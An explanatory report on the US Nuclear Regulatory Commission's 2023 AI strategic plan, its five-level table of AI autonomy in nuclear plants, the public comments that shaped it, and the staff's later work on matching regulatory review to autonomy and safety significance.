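# Levels of AI autonomy in the NRC's AI strategic plan

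## The five levels and what they mean

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear plants and the users of nuclear materials. Its jobs include issuing licenses, conducting inspections, enforcing regulations and planning for incidents (NRC, 2026). A company needs an NRC license to run a power reactor, and the agency can inspect the plant for as long as the company holds the license.

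The NRC published its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 (NUREG-2261, or the 2023 plan) in May 2023. Most of it is about preparing the agency's own staff, through research, hiring, training and a steering committee. Table 1 sorts uses of AI in commercial nuclear activities into five levels. The levels range from no AI to an algorithm running equipment that matters to safety, with no human stepping in or watching.

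The NRC staff wrote the plan because they expected to have AI to review. They began surveying the field in fiscal year 2021. They listed the agency's existing projects that involved AI, issued a public request for information about the industry's plans, and held workshops in June, August and November 2021. This work led them to think that companies could start deploying AI in the near future. In the 2023 plan they anticipated that "within the next few years" an existing plant, or an applicant for a new one, might use AI in a way that needs the NRC's approval or oversight. They thought some of the algorithms could be of kinds the agency had never evaluated.

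Readers looking for the plan could confuse it with the NRC's FY26 AI Strategic Plan of September 2025 (the 2025 plan), which has almost the same title but is about the agency's own adoption of AI and is not the source of the levels. They may also see "super intelligence (SI)" where they expect "artificial intelligence," because the agency has been replacing the older term in its communications since an executive order of September 29, 2026. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* web page explains that both terms refer to the same technologies.

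### AI, automation and autonomy

The 2023 plan defines AI as a machine-based system that can "go beyond defined results and scenarios" and emulate human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action. It can also make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. The staff adapted the definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and count machine learning, deep learning and natural language processing as kinds of AI.

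This is broad enough to include both a model that learns from sensor data to predict when a pump will wear out and a language model that drafts maintenance instructions. It excludes ordinary control software, where a programmer has specified in advance what should happen in each case.

The staff distinguish AI from autonomy in the plan and point out that many AI tools help a person decide without replacing anyone. In a footnote, they define autonomy by contrast with automation. An automated system performs a specific task by predefined rules. Their example is the reactor protection system, which shuts down, or "trips," the reactor when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. Engineers chose both the limit and the response beforehand. In an autonomous system, training an algorithm on data determines both when the system acts and what it does.

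When a protection system trips a reactor automatically, it performs one of the plant's most important safety functions without a human. Under the footnote, this is still automation, and if the system contains no AI, it belongs at NRC Level 0. So the five levels don't measure how much a machine does without people. A plant could run almost entirely on fixed rules, with very little for its staff to do, and still be at Level 0.

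The word "both" in the footnote also leaves a gap. Suppose a trained model judges that a cooling pump is about to fail, and a fixed rule then starts the standby pump. Training determined when the system acts but not what it does, so the system is neither automation nor autonomy as the staff define them. It still contains AI, so it needs a row in the table. NRC Level 3 seems the best fit if somebody is supervising, but readers have to judge that for themselves because the footnote doesn't cover this case.

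### Table 1, row by row

The table below paraphrases the five rows of the NRC's table, which has only two columns, for the level's name and its potential uses. The split into who decides and who acts is an interpretation of the NRC's descriptions.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Could the AI affect plant safety, security or control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC Level 0: AI not used | People, or automation with fixed rules | People, or automation with fixed rules | There is no AI to have an effect |
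| NRC Level 1: Insight | A human, with a machine's assistance | A human, or software in the case of business processes | No |
| NRC Level 2: Collaboration | A human, who vets an algorithm's recommendations | The human | Yes |
| NRC Level 3: Operation | An algorithm, under human supervision | The algorithm | Yes |
| NRC Level 4: Fully autonomous | An algorithm | The algorithm, without relying on human intervention or oversight | Yes |

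The plan gives no worked examples for the levels, so these are invented. At NRC Level 0, a controller opens a valve whenever the water in a tank falls below a fixed mark. At NRC Level 1, a model forecasts how many contractors the next refueling outage will need, and a planner uses the forecast to draw up the staffing budget. If the forecast is wrong, the company wastes money, but the error doesn't harm the reactor.

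At NRC Level 2, for example, a model detects an odd vibration in a cooling-water pump and recommends switching to the spare. The shift supervisor checks the readings, agrees, and has an operator make the switch. A bad recommendation could affect safety, but only if a person accepts it and carries it out.

At NRC Level 3, a trained controller raises and lowers reactor power to follow demand on the electricity grid without waiting for an operator's agreement. An operator in the control room watches and can take over. At NRC Level 4, a trained controller starts up a small reactor at a remote site, changes its power and shuts it down. The controller also retunes itself as the fuel ages, and nobody on or off the site monitors the reactor.

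The NRC's levels reflect both the harm a system failure could cause and the human's role. A human makes the decision at both NRC Level 1 and NRC Level 2, which differ mostly in how much a failure could harm safety or security. Work at Level 1 "would not affect" the plant's safety, security and control, while work at Level 2 could. From Level 2 upward, every row contains the same "could affect" phrase, and only the human's role changes.

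As a result, some systems don't clearly fit any level. For example, software that reads, approves and pays invoices sounds like NRC Level 4 if it decides and acts alone, but it doesn't meet that level's description because it can't affect the reactor. The staff would probably put it under NRC Level 1, where they mention "business process automation", even though that level's heading is about human decision-making with a machine's help.

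"Could affect" also has no size attached. A model that recommends when to test a backup pump and a model that recommends when to shut down the reactor are both at NRC Level 2, provided a person vets the advice. (Read literally, the phrase "plant safety/security and control" would require a system to touch control as well as safety or security before it leaves NRC Level 1. The staff probably didn't mean that.)

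"Human oversight" at NRC Level 3 is also ambiguous. It could mean an operator ready to intervene immediately or an engineer who reads the log the next morning, a difference that matters when a fault develops quickly. At NRC Level 4, which describes an algorithm responsible for "operation, control, and intelligent adaptation", the unclear term is "adaptation". A controller that runs unsupervised but stopped learning before it was installed doesn't adapt in the fullest sense. It can't be at NRC Level 3 either, because nobody oversees it. NRC Level 4 is the sensible classification, but the wording doesn't clearly cover such a controller.

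### One sentence, and how much weight it bears

The 2023 plan connects the levels to the regulator's work in one sentence. In it, the staff wrote that systems at higher levels depend less on people to step in or keep watch, so they "may require greater regulatory scrutiny." The plan gives no further argument for the link. The reasoning seems to be that a person who vets or supervises an algorithm is a safeguard against its mistakes, so without that person the algorithm needs closer scrutiny.

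The "may" in that sentence leaves open that a system at a high level needs no extra attention, or that one at a low level needs a lot. The word is easy to lose in retelling. In July 2022, when the plan was still a draft with levels from 1 to 4, Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) reported that regulatory measures "will vary" with a project's place on the scale, although the draft sentence it went on to quote used "may". The title of Table 1 also calls the levels "notional", meaning that they illustrate an idea.

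The staff did not intend the level alone to determine how far the NRC should get involved. They wrote that the agency would consider "the multiple criteria necessary" to decide this at each level, but they didn't name the criteria. Elsewhere in the plan they list fifteen technical considerations for regulatory decisions, including explainability, robustness and data drift (a change over time in the data a model receives), but they don't assign any of them to particular levels. They left setting requirements for different degrees of autonomy for later, under the first of the plan's five goals.

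Even without the hedges, the table would not be binding. The 2023 plan is part of NUREG, a series of NRC reports that includes technical studies, conference proceedings and brochures. According to a notice at the front of the plan, binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licenses and orders, not in NUREG publications. A plant owner therefore can't violate Table 1, and an NRC reviewer who wants more evidence about a system at NRC Level 3 needs a basis other than the table for requesting it.

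### What scrutiny can consist of

The NRC's scrutiny of a system at a US plant ranges from none to a lengthy review before anyone may switch the system on. How much scrutiny a system gets depends on existing regulations, which the NRC wrote without considering autonomy levels.

The NRC's *Safety-related* glossary entry applies the term to the systems, structures, components, procedures and controls that must keep working during and after design-basis events, the accidents and natural hazards that a plant's designers have to plan for. Its example is shutting down the reactor and keeping it safely shut down. *§ 54.4 Scope*, part of the NRC's license renewal rules, adds keeping intact the boundary that holds the reactor's pressurized coolant. Table 1 uses a looser test, which is whether equipment can affect how the plant runs. Turbine controls meet that test even though they are often not safety-related.

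The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines an operator as an individual licensed to manipulate a facility's controls, so software can't hold such a license. For a reactor, "controls" means the apparatus that directly affects its power level or its reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is speeding up or slowing down). The hypothetical controller at NRC Level 3, which moves reactor power up and down by itself, would therefore be doing what the regulations describe as an operator's work. Part 53, a newer framework for commercial plants, has a similar definition but applies it only to a class called "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facilities.

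A lot of software gets no attention from the NRC. The outage-staffing forecast is probably one example, since it changes neither the plant nor the analysis that supports its license.

Inspection is the next step up. Inspectors examine actions that a licensee has usually taken without asking permission first. The NRC inspects operating reactors under the Reactor Oversight Process, which includes a baseline inspection program. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC recently approved the largest revisions to the process since it began in April 2000, covering the baseline inspections and how the agency screens inspectors' findings.

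A licensee may make some changes on its own authority under section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59). This rule probably matters more than any other for AI at existing plants, because it determines when the owner must ask the NRC first. Its baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses showing that it can withstand accidents. The eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* amounts to a series of checks.

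The licensee first works out whether it is making a "change" at all, which means altering the facility or its procedures in a way that affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. It then checks whether the change would require new technical specifications, the operating limits and conditions that form part of the license. If so, it needs an amendment. If not, it goes through eight criteria, and meeting any one of them also means getting an amendment first. The change must not:

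- increase the frequency of an accident in the report by more than a minimal amount;
- increase the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety by more than a minimal amount;
- increase the consequences of an accident in the report by more than a minimal amount;
- increase the consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety by more than a minimal amount;
- make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report;
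- make possible a malfunction of equipment important to safety with a different result from any in the report;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive fission products;
- depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes.

A licensee whose change meets all these conditions can make it, but must record why it needed no amendment, keep that record, and send the NRC a brief description of such changes at least every 24 months. The NRC's guidance for inspectors (2001) covers these records and reports, so inspectors may later find errors in the licensee's evaluation.

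None of the eight criteria mentions AI or whether a human makes the decision, but a change in autonomy can still require an evaluation, because the procedures in a safety analysis report include "assumed operator actions and response times." If the report assumes that an operator will open a valve within ten minutes, and the owner gives that job to an algorithm, the owner has to evaluate the change. Moving from NRC Level 2 to NRC Level 3 will often involve this kind of handover.

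But the rule and the table can also rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose engineers want to replace a computer code described in the safety report, which calculates fuel temperatures during an accident, with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network would not operate any plant equipment, and an engineer would check every result, so this is NRC Level 2 at most. Unless the NRC has already approved the network for that purpose, though, the change is a departure from the described method, and the owner needs an amendment. A trained controller that runs some minor cooling equipment while an operator watches is NRC Level 3 if it could affect control of the plant, yet it might need no prior approval if it passes the checks. Passing them could be hard, because the engineers would have to argue that a malfunction would have no new kind of result. To do that, they need a fair idea of how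 the controller malfunctions, which they may not have for a learned system.

If a change fails the checks, the licensee applies for a license amendment and can't make the change until the NRC grants it. This is called prior review and approval, and it is what people usually mean by heavy scrutiny. The licensee has to show that the change is safe, and the NRC's reviewers can ask for more evidence before they decide.

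If a proposal conflicts with a regulation, an amendment alone isn't enough. The applicant then needs an exemption, which lets one facility depart from a rule, or the NRC has to write a new rule for everyone. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calling exemptions "inefficient," "not predictable," and "not clear." Reducing the need for them is a recurring theme of the large package of reactor rules the agency proposed in July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

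That package would loosen 10 CFR 50.59 in two ways. Licensees could use numerical risk estimates, such as the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core, to help show that a change causes no "more than minimal increase." They could also change some analysis methods without prior approval if they follow an NRC-approved program for verifying and validating models. Power Magazine describes this as a move from reviewing each model toward reviewing how a licensee establishes that its models are credible. The neural network in the example above might then go into use without an amendment, assuming such a program could handle a learned model. The comment period closed on August 31, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February 26, 2027, as the expected date of the final rule. Licensees have to use the existing test until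 a final rule takes effect.

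## How the table was drafted and disputed, 2022 to 2023

Five NRC staff members prepared the draft plan, which the agency released in June 2022. Its Table 1 had four levels, numbered 1 to 4. In July the NRC (2022) asked for comments on the plan's strategy and goals and on the challenges the agency might face. The public had until August 19 to reply, and the staff held a two-hour webinar on August 3. The final plan came out on May 31, 2023, and added a fifth level, NRC Level 0.

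The NRC staff divided seven written submissions and the remarks made at the webinar into 105 comments. The NRC's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix* prints each comment beside a reply. Many are about timetables, fees, training and procurement, but nine relate to the autonomy levels. Those nine came from the industry's trade association, a reactor vendor, two developers of new reactors, an AI software company and a university researcher.

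### From four levels to five

The original four rows, NRC Levels 1 to 4, have the same wording in the NRC draft and the final plan, apart from a hyphen in "decision-making". The sentence connecting higher levels with greater regulatory scrutiny is also unchanged. In response to comments, the NRC made several changes to the text around the table but none to the rows that commenters criticized.

The origin of NRC Level 0 is unclear. No one asked for it in the 105 comments, and the staff don't mention it in their replies. It may have come from inside the agency, or from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of independent experts who advise the NRC. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022) shows that an ACRS subcommittee had a briefing on the agency's AI activities on November 16, 2022, midway between the draft and the final plan. The transcript listed in the NRC's *2022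 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Meeting Schedule and Related Documents* is probably the best place to look for an explanation.

The new row helps with a problem that two commenters noticed. Ross Moore of Oklo, a company developing small reactors, thought NRC Level 4 might mix AI with ordinary automation. Its heading, machine decision-making with no human intervention, could also describe a controller that follows fixed rules, and the NRC already had a regulatory framework for those. He asked whether the staff intended this and whether they could separate the two. The NRC agreed that the two differ, but replied that NRC Level 4 is specifically about AI and pointed to the footnote that distinguishes automation from autonomy. It made no change in response to his comment.

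The staff were right about the text, since the row's description begins with "fully autonomous AI". Still, Moore misread the heading, or at least worried that others would, even though the footnote was already in the draft. NRC Level 0 gives him much of what he wanted, because a controller with fixed rules now has its own row. This matters to companies planning reactors with few or no operators, because those reactors may rely on a lot of automation and very little AI.

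The other commenter, the AI software company DataRobot, objected to a diagram in the draft that counted robotic process automation as a kind of AI. Robotic process automation is software that does repetitive office work, such as copying figures from one form to another, by following rules that a person has written. DataRobot pointed out that this software makes no predictions from data, and the NRC removed it from the diagram. A form-copying script was therefore AI under the draft, presumably at NRC Level 1, but is at NRC Level 0 under the final plan. The staff left "business process automation" in the NRC Level 1 row, so readers have to infer that it now means only automation that includes some AI.

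Dan Solitz, a member of the public, worried about machines replacing people, with or without AI. He had worked at a particle-board plant where an operator checked that a press was clear before closing it. Another plant gained two or three loads a day by letting relays close the press, and watching this made him "very nervous." He asked if the NRC was considering something similar for reactors, such as calculating how much fuel had burned up and automatically withdrawing control rods to compensate. The NRC didn't name any uses and referred him to its 2021 workshops.

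The relays would be at NRC Level 0, even though they took over a safety check from a human. The rod system would also be at Level 0 if engineers had programmed the whole calculation. If it had learned from data when to move the rods and how far, it would be at Level 3 or 4, depending on whether anyone supervised it.

### How much is "could"?

The boundary between NRC Level 1 and NRC Level 2 was probably the most important one in the table for owners of existing plants, because it marked where non-safety work ended. Table 1 puts that point where an AI system "could affect" safety, security and control. James Slider of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, told the NRC that plant owners wanted to gain experience with AI on business systems and other non-safety work. Without clear guidance, they were unlikely to attempt anything that needed NRC review.

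NEI called "could" an "all-encompassing word" and wanted more specific wording in the rows for NRC Levels 2 to 4. Bradley Fox of NuclearN, which had an AI product running in what he took to be NRC Level 1, asked for guidance on what the word means. He said that in his years as an engineer, inspectors and others had interpreted "could" in many different ways, which had led to evaluations and discussions. He added that someone could theoretically argue that many of a plant's systems, including search algorithms, could affect safety.

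The NRC disagreed with NEI. It agreed with Fox that clear guidance would reduce unneeded evaluations, but it kept the word and gave both of them the same explanation. The staff couldn't yet say which AI applications would need approval or oversight, or what aspects of them might affect safety, so they had chosen to emphasize the potential for an effect. They also repeated that the plan was a guide for the agency and not guidance for licensees.

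This is a reasonable position for a planning document written before there were any applications to look at, since a narrow definition might have excluded something that later mattered. But the position was of little use to a company deciding whether it needed to apply, and the NRC couldn't yet tell the industry which AI to submit. When NEI asked when the agency would be ready for an application that included AI, the NRC replied that it could already review one.

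Neither NEI nor Fox proposed a replacement for "could", although 10 CFR 50.59 already contained one candidate, the "more than minimal" threshold. If Table 1 used a similar threshold, a document search tool could stay at NRC Level 1 even though somebody can imagine a chain of errors leading from a bad search result to a damaged pump. People would still argue about how often a learned model misleads its users, for which there may be little data, but the dispute would be over the size of an effect rather than whether one is conceivable.

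Marty Murphy of the nuclear supplier Curtiss-Wright raised a related concern that NRC staff might use inspection procedures to develop new positions on AI that needs no specific NRC approval. He asked whether the agency's Committee to Review Generic Requirements would check those positions. The NRC answered that its existing policies, including Management Directive 8.4, give licensees a way to raise concerns about new agency positions. So an owner who thinks inspectors are turning a vague term into a requirement can object, but only after the disagreement has started.

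### One criterion or several

NEI objected more broadly that autonomy alone can't determine how involved the NRC should be. At the webinar, Slider said the table implied a single criterion, but he thought the answer was more complicated. Nextgov had read the table the same way in July, when it described the levels as a hierarchy based on a system's human-machine interaction. Slider asked what else would distinguish NRC Level 2 from NRC Level 3. He sketched a case in which the NRC might review a Level 2 use while a Level 3 use fell outside its responsibilities, the reverse of what the plan would lead people to expect.

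In its written comments, NEI agreed that the NRC would have little or no need to weigh in on uses at NRC Level 1 and could have a substantial role at NRC Level 4. It saw a problem with the levels in between, and gave the example of "forward-looking modeling" at one of the lower levels. Suppose a model predicts how quickly radiation will make the steel of a reactor vessel brittle, and an engineer uses the prediction to help decide how many more years the plant can run. The model does not operate any equipment, and a human makes the decision. Yet an error could go unnoticed for years, and the vessel is among the hardest parts of the plant to replace.

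The NRC agreed with this comment and added the clause committing the staff to consider "the multiple criteria necessary" to determine the appropriate regulatory involvement for each level. The wording is close to NEI's, except that NEI had written that multiple criteria "might be necessary". The staff also told NEI that the work under the plan's first goal was intended to define the NRC's involvement at each level, and that the levels might evolve.

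The new clause is a smaller concession than it seems. The staff didn't name the criteria, and they wrote of the appropriate involvement "for each level", which implies that all systems at a level should get the same treatment. NEI's example suggests that they shouldn't. The vessel model and a model that recommends when to change an air filter might both be at NRC Level 2, but they need different amounts of review. The criteria would have to apply to individual systems and treat the level as one of several factors.

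### Models that change, and models used only in design

Tyler Cody of the Virginia Tech National Security Institute suggested what some of the other facts could be. He began with the "no free lunch" theorems of statistical learning theory, which he took to suggest that no single model can be the best for all conditions. A developer fits a model to the conditions in its training data, but the data reaching the model change when equipment wears, people use the equipment differently, or a technician tightens something. The model's performance should be expected to change as well, so a test before installation can't establish whether it will keep working.

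In Cody's view, anyone assigning an autonomy level should therefore also ask whether the system will need to adapt over time, whether the distribution of its data is changing, and whether it keeps learning while in use. The answers would indicate how much to worry about unexpected changes in its behavior, and whether the plant should link its rules for altering physical equipment to its rules for altering the AI.

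Cody overstated part of this when he said that a model that fitted the old conditions well must "by definition" fit the new ones worse. A shift in the data can leave accuracy unchanged, or even improve it if the new cases are easier. He also conceded at the webinar that conditions in a nuclear setting are very constrained, which limits how far the data are likely to shift. His main point still holds. Whether a model keeps learning is a separate matter from who supervises it. An advisory model at NRC Level 2 might retrain itself every night, while a controller at NRC Level 3 might never change after installation. Only the row for NRC Level 4 mentions adaptation.

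Edward Chen, commenting as a member of the public, described three options for a developer. The first is a locked model, which never changes. This makes it easier to review, but he expected it to become irrelevant as the reactor ages. The second is to release updated locked models from time to time, but operators may then not know which version to trust when two disagree. He considered the third, a model that learns continuously within built-in limits, "incredibly dangerous" because such limits are so hard to specify fully. The NRC did not accept that a locked model always becomes irrelevant, and it declined to speculate about designs that nobody had submitted. It had not reviewed any AI application that would keep learning in operation.

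These two commenters had more influence on the plan than the whole of the industry did, at least if one counts the entries in Table 2, the list of technical considerations for regulatory decisions. The draft had only a sentence naming eight areas for research: explainability, trustworthiness, bias, robustness, ethics, security, risks and technical readiness. The NRC kept the first six, turned "risks" into "risk analysis", dropped technical readiness and added eight more:

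- test, evaluation, verification and validation
- assurance processes
- model maintenance
- domain adaptation (adjusting a model to new conditions)
- data drift
- fielded performance degradation (a model getting worse in use)
- life cycle management
- data quality, quantity, applicability and uncertainty

All eight entries appear in the NRC's replies to comments from Chen or Cody, though other people had also asked for some of them. Most concern what happens to a model over time, which was largely missing from the draft. But the staff never said the list was the "multiple criteria" they had promised to consider, and it would be incomplete as a set of criteria. Only "risk analysis" comes close to covering how much harm a failure could do, and no entry covers how well a human can supervise the system.

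Brian Golchert of the reactor vendor Westinghouse asked about AI that never runs in a plant. His company was considering using machine learning to design or improve products, and he wanted to know whether it would have to submit the AI to the NRC if it then tested the finished product in the traditional way. He thought it shouldn't matter how the company had arrived at the design.

The NRC responded by adding a reference to design. The final plan covers AI used for "the design and operation of nuclear facilities" and cites the levels in Table 1 as examples of such uses. This made clear that design tools are within the plan's scope, but it did not settle whether Westinghouse has to submit them. The staff left that question for the work under the first goal.

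Golchert's argument depends on how good the tests are. If engineers can test a valve in every condition it will meet, they can ignore how its shape was chosen. They can't test a component that has to survive a severe accident as thoroughly, because nobody can stage every possible accident, so they rely partly on analysis. If the same AI tool produced both the design and the analysis, a test might not expose its mistakes.

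Design tools also fit the table awkwardly. Golchert assumed that his would be at NRC Level 1, perhaps because "optimization" is in that row. But a badly designed safety component could affect plant safety, which suggests NRC Level 2 if an engineer vets the design. Bringing design into the plan without rewording the rows probably moved some tools up a level, and it isn't clear that anyone intended this.

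### Fallible machines and fallible people

X-energy, which is developing a gas-cooled reactor, questioned the assumption behind the scale. At the webinar, the company's Ian Davis noted that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, regularly reports on events that operators cause. A developer might use AI to prevent more of these events by reducing the human's role. The NRC would then have to decide whether it trusted the human or the AI more, and Davis wanted a way to measure how trustworthy each was. His colleague Clevin Canales later asked in writing how the agency would make that comparison as systems approached NRC Levels 3 and 4, "given that neither can be perfect."

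The NRC replied that it would consider trustworthiness, including in human-machine interaction, when it developed its framework. It did not change the plan.

The point deserved a fuller answer because the plan links higher levels of autonomy to greater scrutiny, since they involve less human oversight. That makes sense if oversight mostly removes errors, but a supervisor can also add errors by overriding an algorithm that was right.

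Suppose an algorithm makes the wrong decision with probability *p*. A supervisor catches a fraction *c* of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overrides a fraction *w* of the right ones. The chance of a wrong final decision is then *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*w*, compared with *p* without supervision. When *p* is small, supervision reduces errors only if *w* is less than about *pc*.

In a hypothetical case, the algorithm is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and the supervisor catches 90 percent of its mistakes. If the supervisor also wrongly overrides one good decision in 2,000, the combined error rate is about 6 in 10,000, which is better than the algorithm's 10 in 10,000. If the supervisor wrongly overrides one in 500, the combined rate is about 21 in 10,000, and the plant would have fewer errors without a supervisor. As the algorithm gets better, the supervisor has to be more careful to still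 reduce errors overall.

This model is crude because it treats all errors as equally bad, when a needless shutdown usually costs money and a missed one can damage the reactor. A supervisor may also be most valuable in rare situations missing from the algorithm's training data, and average rates don't show those.

X-energy's point that the machine will sometimes be safer than the operator, even if correct, is not a reason for the NRC to look less closely at systems with no supervisor. To show that removing the operator improves safety, an applicant has to know how often the algorithm fails, and demonstrating a usefully low failure rate takes a lot of evidence, which the NRC would have to examine. X-energy's objection does undermine the idea that a higher level means a more dangerous system. A system at NRC Level 4 might need the most review and still be safer than the Level 3 system it replaces.

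### Two questions on one scale

Several of these disputes arise because placing an AI system in Table 1 depends on two questions, who makes the decision and whether the AI could affect the plant's safety, security and control. The grid below separates these two questions. Its layout is an interpretation of the NRC's descriptions.

| | AI would not affect safety, security and control | AI could affect safety, security and control |
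|---|---|---|
| A human decides, with help from AI | NRC Level 1 | NRC Level 2 |
| An algorithm decides, and a human supervises | No clear level | NRC Level 3 |
| An algorithm decides, and nobody supervises | No clear level | NRC Level 4 |

NRC Level 0 is outside the grid because it contains no AI.

The invoice software discussed earlier acts alone on a task that can't affect the reactor, so it belongs in the bottom left cell. Putting it at NRC Level 1 keeps a harmless office tool out of the level that the plan suggests may need the most scrutiny. But NRC Level 1 then covers every degree of autonomy for harmless tasks, from forecasts that a planner consults to software that nobody monitors.

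Readers can make the table consistent by taking the questions in a fixed order. If the system contains no AI, it is NRC Level 0. If it contains AI but couldn't affect safety, security and control, it is NRC Level 1. The human's role matters only for the remaining systems, which it sorts into NRC Levels 2, 3 and 4. This procedure gives the invoice software a level, and it's probably close to what the staff had in mind, but it doesn't match their account of the table. In replies to NEI and Fox, the NRC described the table as "focused on the attribute of autonomy". Under this procedure, autonomy plays no part in the boundary between NRC Levels 1 and 2, which Fox was asking about.

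A system can also cross that boundary without any change to its software. For example, a model might rank maintenance jobs by cost to help managers prepare a budget, which is NRC Level 1. A year later, planners who have come to trust the ranking might start using it to decide which repairs to safety equipment can wait. The model is then at NRC Level 2, but plant staff might not notice because people usually review software when it changes.

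Some systems that could affect safety still have no obvious row, because the descriptions also depend on who carries out the decision. At NRC Level 2 a human vets a recommendation and carries it out, while at NRC Level 3 an algorithm decides and operates. If software recommends opening three valves, an operator presses "approve", and the software opens them, neither description fits. NRC Level 2 is closer, because the headings are about decisions and the operator made this one. But the operator has only one chance to notice that something is wrong, rather than the several they would have if they opened the valves one at a time.

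The scale's other weakness is that it can rank a system below one that could do less harm. The model that predicts when a reactor vessel will become brittle is at NRC Level 2, below a supervised controller that makes small adjustments to the flow of a minor cooling system, although the vessel model could do more harm. The NRC has since explored separate ratings for autonomy and consequence, which would record both, but someone would then have to decide how to weigh them against each other.

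## How the NRC has tried to match review effort to autonomy, 2023 to 2026

The NRC staff wrote in a reply to NEI that work under the 2023 plan's first goal would define the agency's involvement at each autonomy level. More than three years later, they don't appear to have published that definition. They have kept working on how much review a given AI system needs, but they have come to rely less on autonomy and more on how much harm a failure could do and which existing rules and guides the system touches.

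### Autonomy as one of eight characteristics

Early in 2023 the staff still planned to discuss degrees of regulatory involvement directly. In *Embarking on the Artificial Intelligence Journey*, Luis Betancourt, a branch chief in the NRC's research office, listed a summer workshop on "Scoping Regulatory Engagement Levels and Common Terminology". The workshop the staff held that September was instead titled "AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration".

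Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist who leads the work on the 2023 plan, gave the main staff presentation, *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023). He showed Table 1 unchanged and called it a starting point for discussion. He then listed autonomy with seven other characteristics that might affect a regulatory decision, each with its own range.

| Characteristic | One end of the range | The other end |
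|---|---|---|
| Safety significance | No impact on safety | Consequences with significant safety implications |
| AI autonomy | Automation without AI | Complete AI-driven autonomy |
| Security | Open access to the model, data and code | A closed and fully isolated system |
| Explainability | A black box | Visibility into what the AI does, how and why |
| Model lifecycle | A locked model | Continuous updating |
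| Regulated activity | Use outside regulated activities | Support for a regulated activity |
| Regulatory approval | Rules that set the required performance | Rules that prescribe methods |
| Maturity | A new application with little experience behind it | A commonplace application with extensive use |

Dennis wrote that a graded approach that considers a variety of these characteristics "may determine the level of regulatory review required". He added that the list wasn't exhaustive.

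Dennis's list addresses much of NEI's objection that the table implied a single criterion. Suppose two controllers are both at NRC Level 3, but one is a locked model with years of use in other plants, and the other keeps learning and has never run anywhere. A reviewer using the list could justify treating them differently. The list also puts safety significance first, which the 2023 plan's technical considerations barely covered.

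But Dennis gave no way to combine the eight characteristics. For example, an opaque advisory model at NRC Level 2 that retrains itself every night raises concerns about explainability and lifecycle, while a locked, well-understood controller at NRC Level 4 raises concerns about autonomy. The slides give no way to decide which needs the longer review. "Regulatory approval" is also an odd characteristic to include, because how strict the existing rules are for an activity can't help much in deciding how strict they should be.

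Dennis also defined autonomy differently from the 2023 plan. The plan's footnote treats a system as autonomous if training determines both when it acts and what it does. His slides describe a system that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated, govern itself to some degree, and compensate for failures without outside help. A trained controller that works well in familiar conditions but can't cope with a broken sensor is autonomous under the footnote, but probably not under the newer definition. The staff did not reword Table 1 to match.

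In the presentation, Dennis wanted reviewers of AI in regulated activities to consider how control passes back to a human, how quickly that person has to act, and whether the plant must go to a safe, stable state. Including these fallback questions would have improved the table by making "human oversight" at NRC Level 3 less ambiguous. A system whose operator has thirty seconds to take over needs different evidence from one whose engineer has until the next morning.

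### The promise of a technical basis

The NRC's *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* kept the idea of matching review to levels of autonomy. In it, the staff turned the 2023 plan's goals into tasks with dates. Under Task 1.5, a contractor would write a report on the "technical basis for regulatory rigor applied to different levels of AI-enabled autonomous operations." If the contractor does this well, the NRC will have the argument, missing from the 2023 plan, for linking scrutiny to those levels.

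The schedule was slow. The staff planned to have a contract in place by September 2025, a draft by June 2026 and the final report by December 2026. They gave no date for any guidance or rules based on it, and warned that these might come after the 2023 plan ends in September 2027. (They issued a revised project plan in 2024, which may have moved the dates.)

Task 1.5 is also narrower than the promise to NEI. It covers autonomous operations, including staffing plans and remote operation of reactors, which mostly means NRC Levels 3 and 4. An AI tool that only advises people, such as the predictive model NEI gave as its example, would presumably come under Task 1.3, a general framework for evaluating safety and security. The staff based that framework on the 2023 plan's fifteen technical considerations and did not mention levels.

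The staff presented the workshop's findings and the project plan to a joint meeting of two subcommittees of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) on November 15, 2023. The agenda, in the committee's *Implementing the NRC's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategic Plan Fiscal Years 2023-2027* (2023), allowed 50 minutes for the findings and 90 for the project plan, with no separate item on the autonomy levels.

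### Grading by autonomy and consequence together

The NRC came closest to a usable grading scheme in September 2024, in a paper with the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* sorts AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how significant a failure would be. The CNSC had already been considering a similar approach for a while. Its slides on the NRC's website describe a planned International Atomic Energy Agency publication that would give guidance based on both autonomy and safety significance.

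The regulators split each scale in half. The autonomy scale is divided into "Insight/Collaboration", which combines the headings of NRC Levels 1 and 2, and "Operation/Full Autonomy", which combines those of NRC Levels 3 and 4. The regulators refer readers to the 2023 plan for these terms. The other scale separates failures that have minimal or no impact on safety or security from those that could have a significant impact. The paper numbers the resulting regions from one to four.

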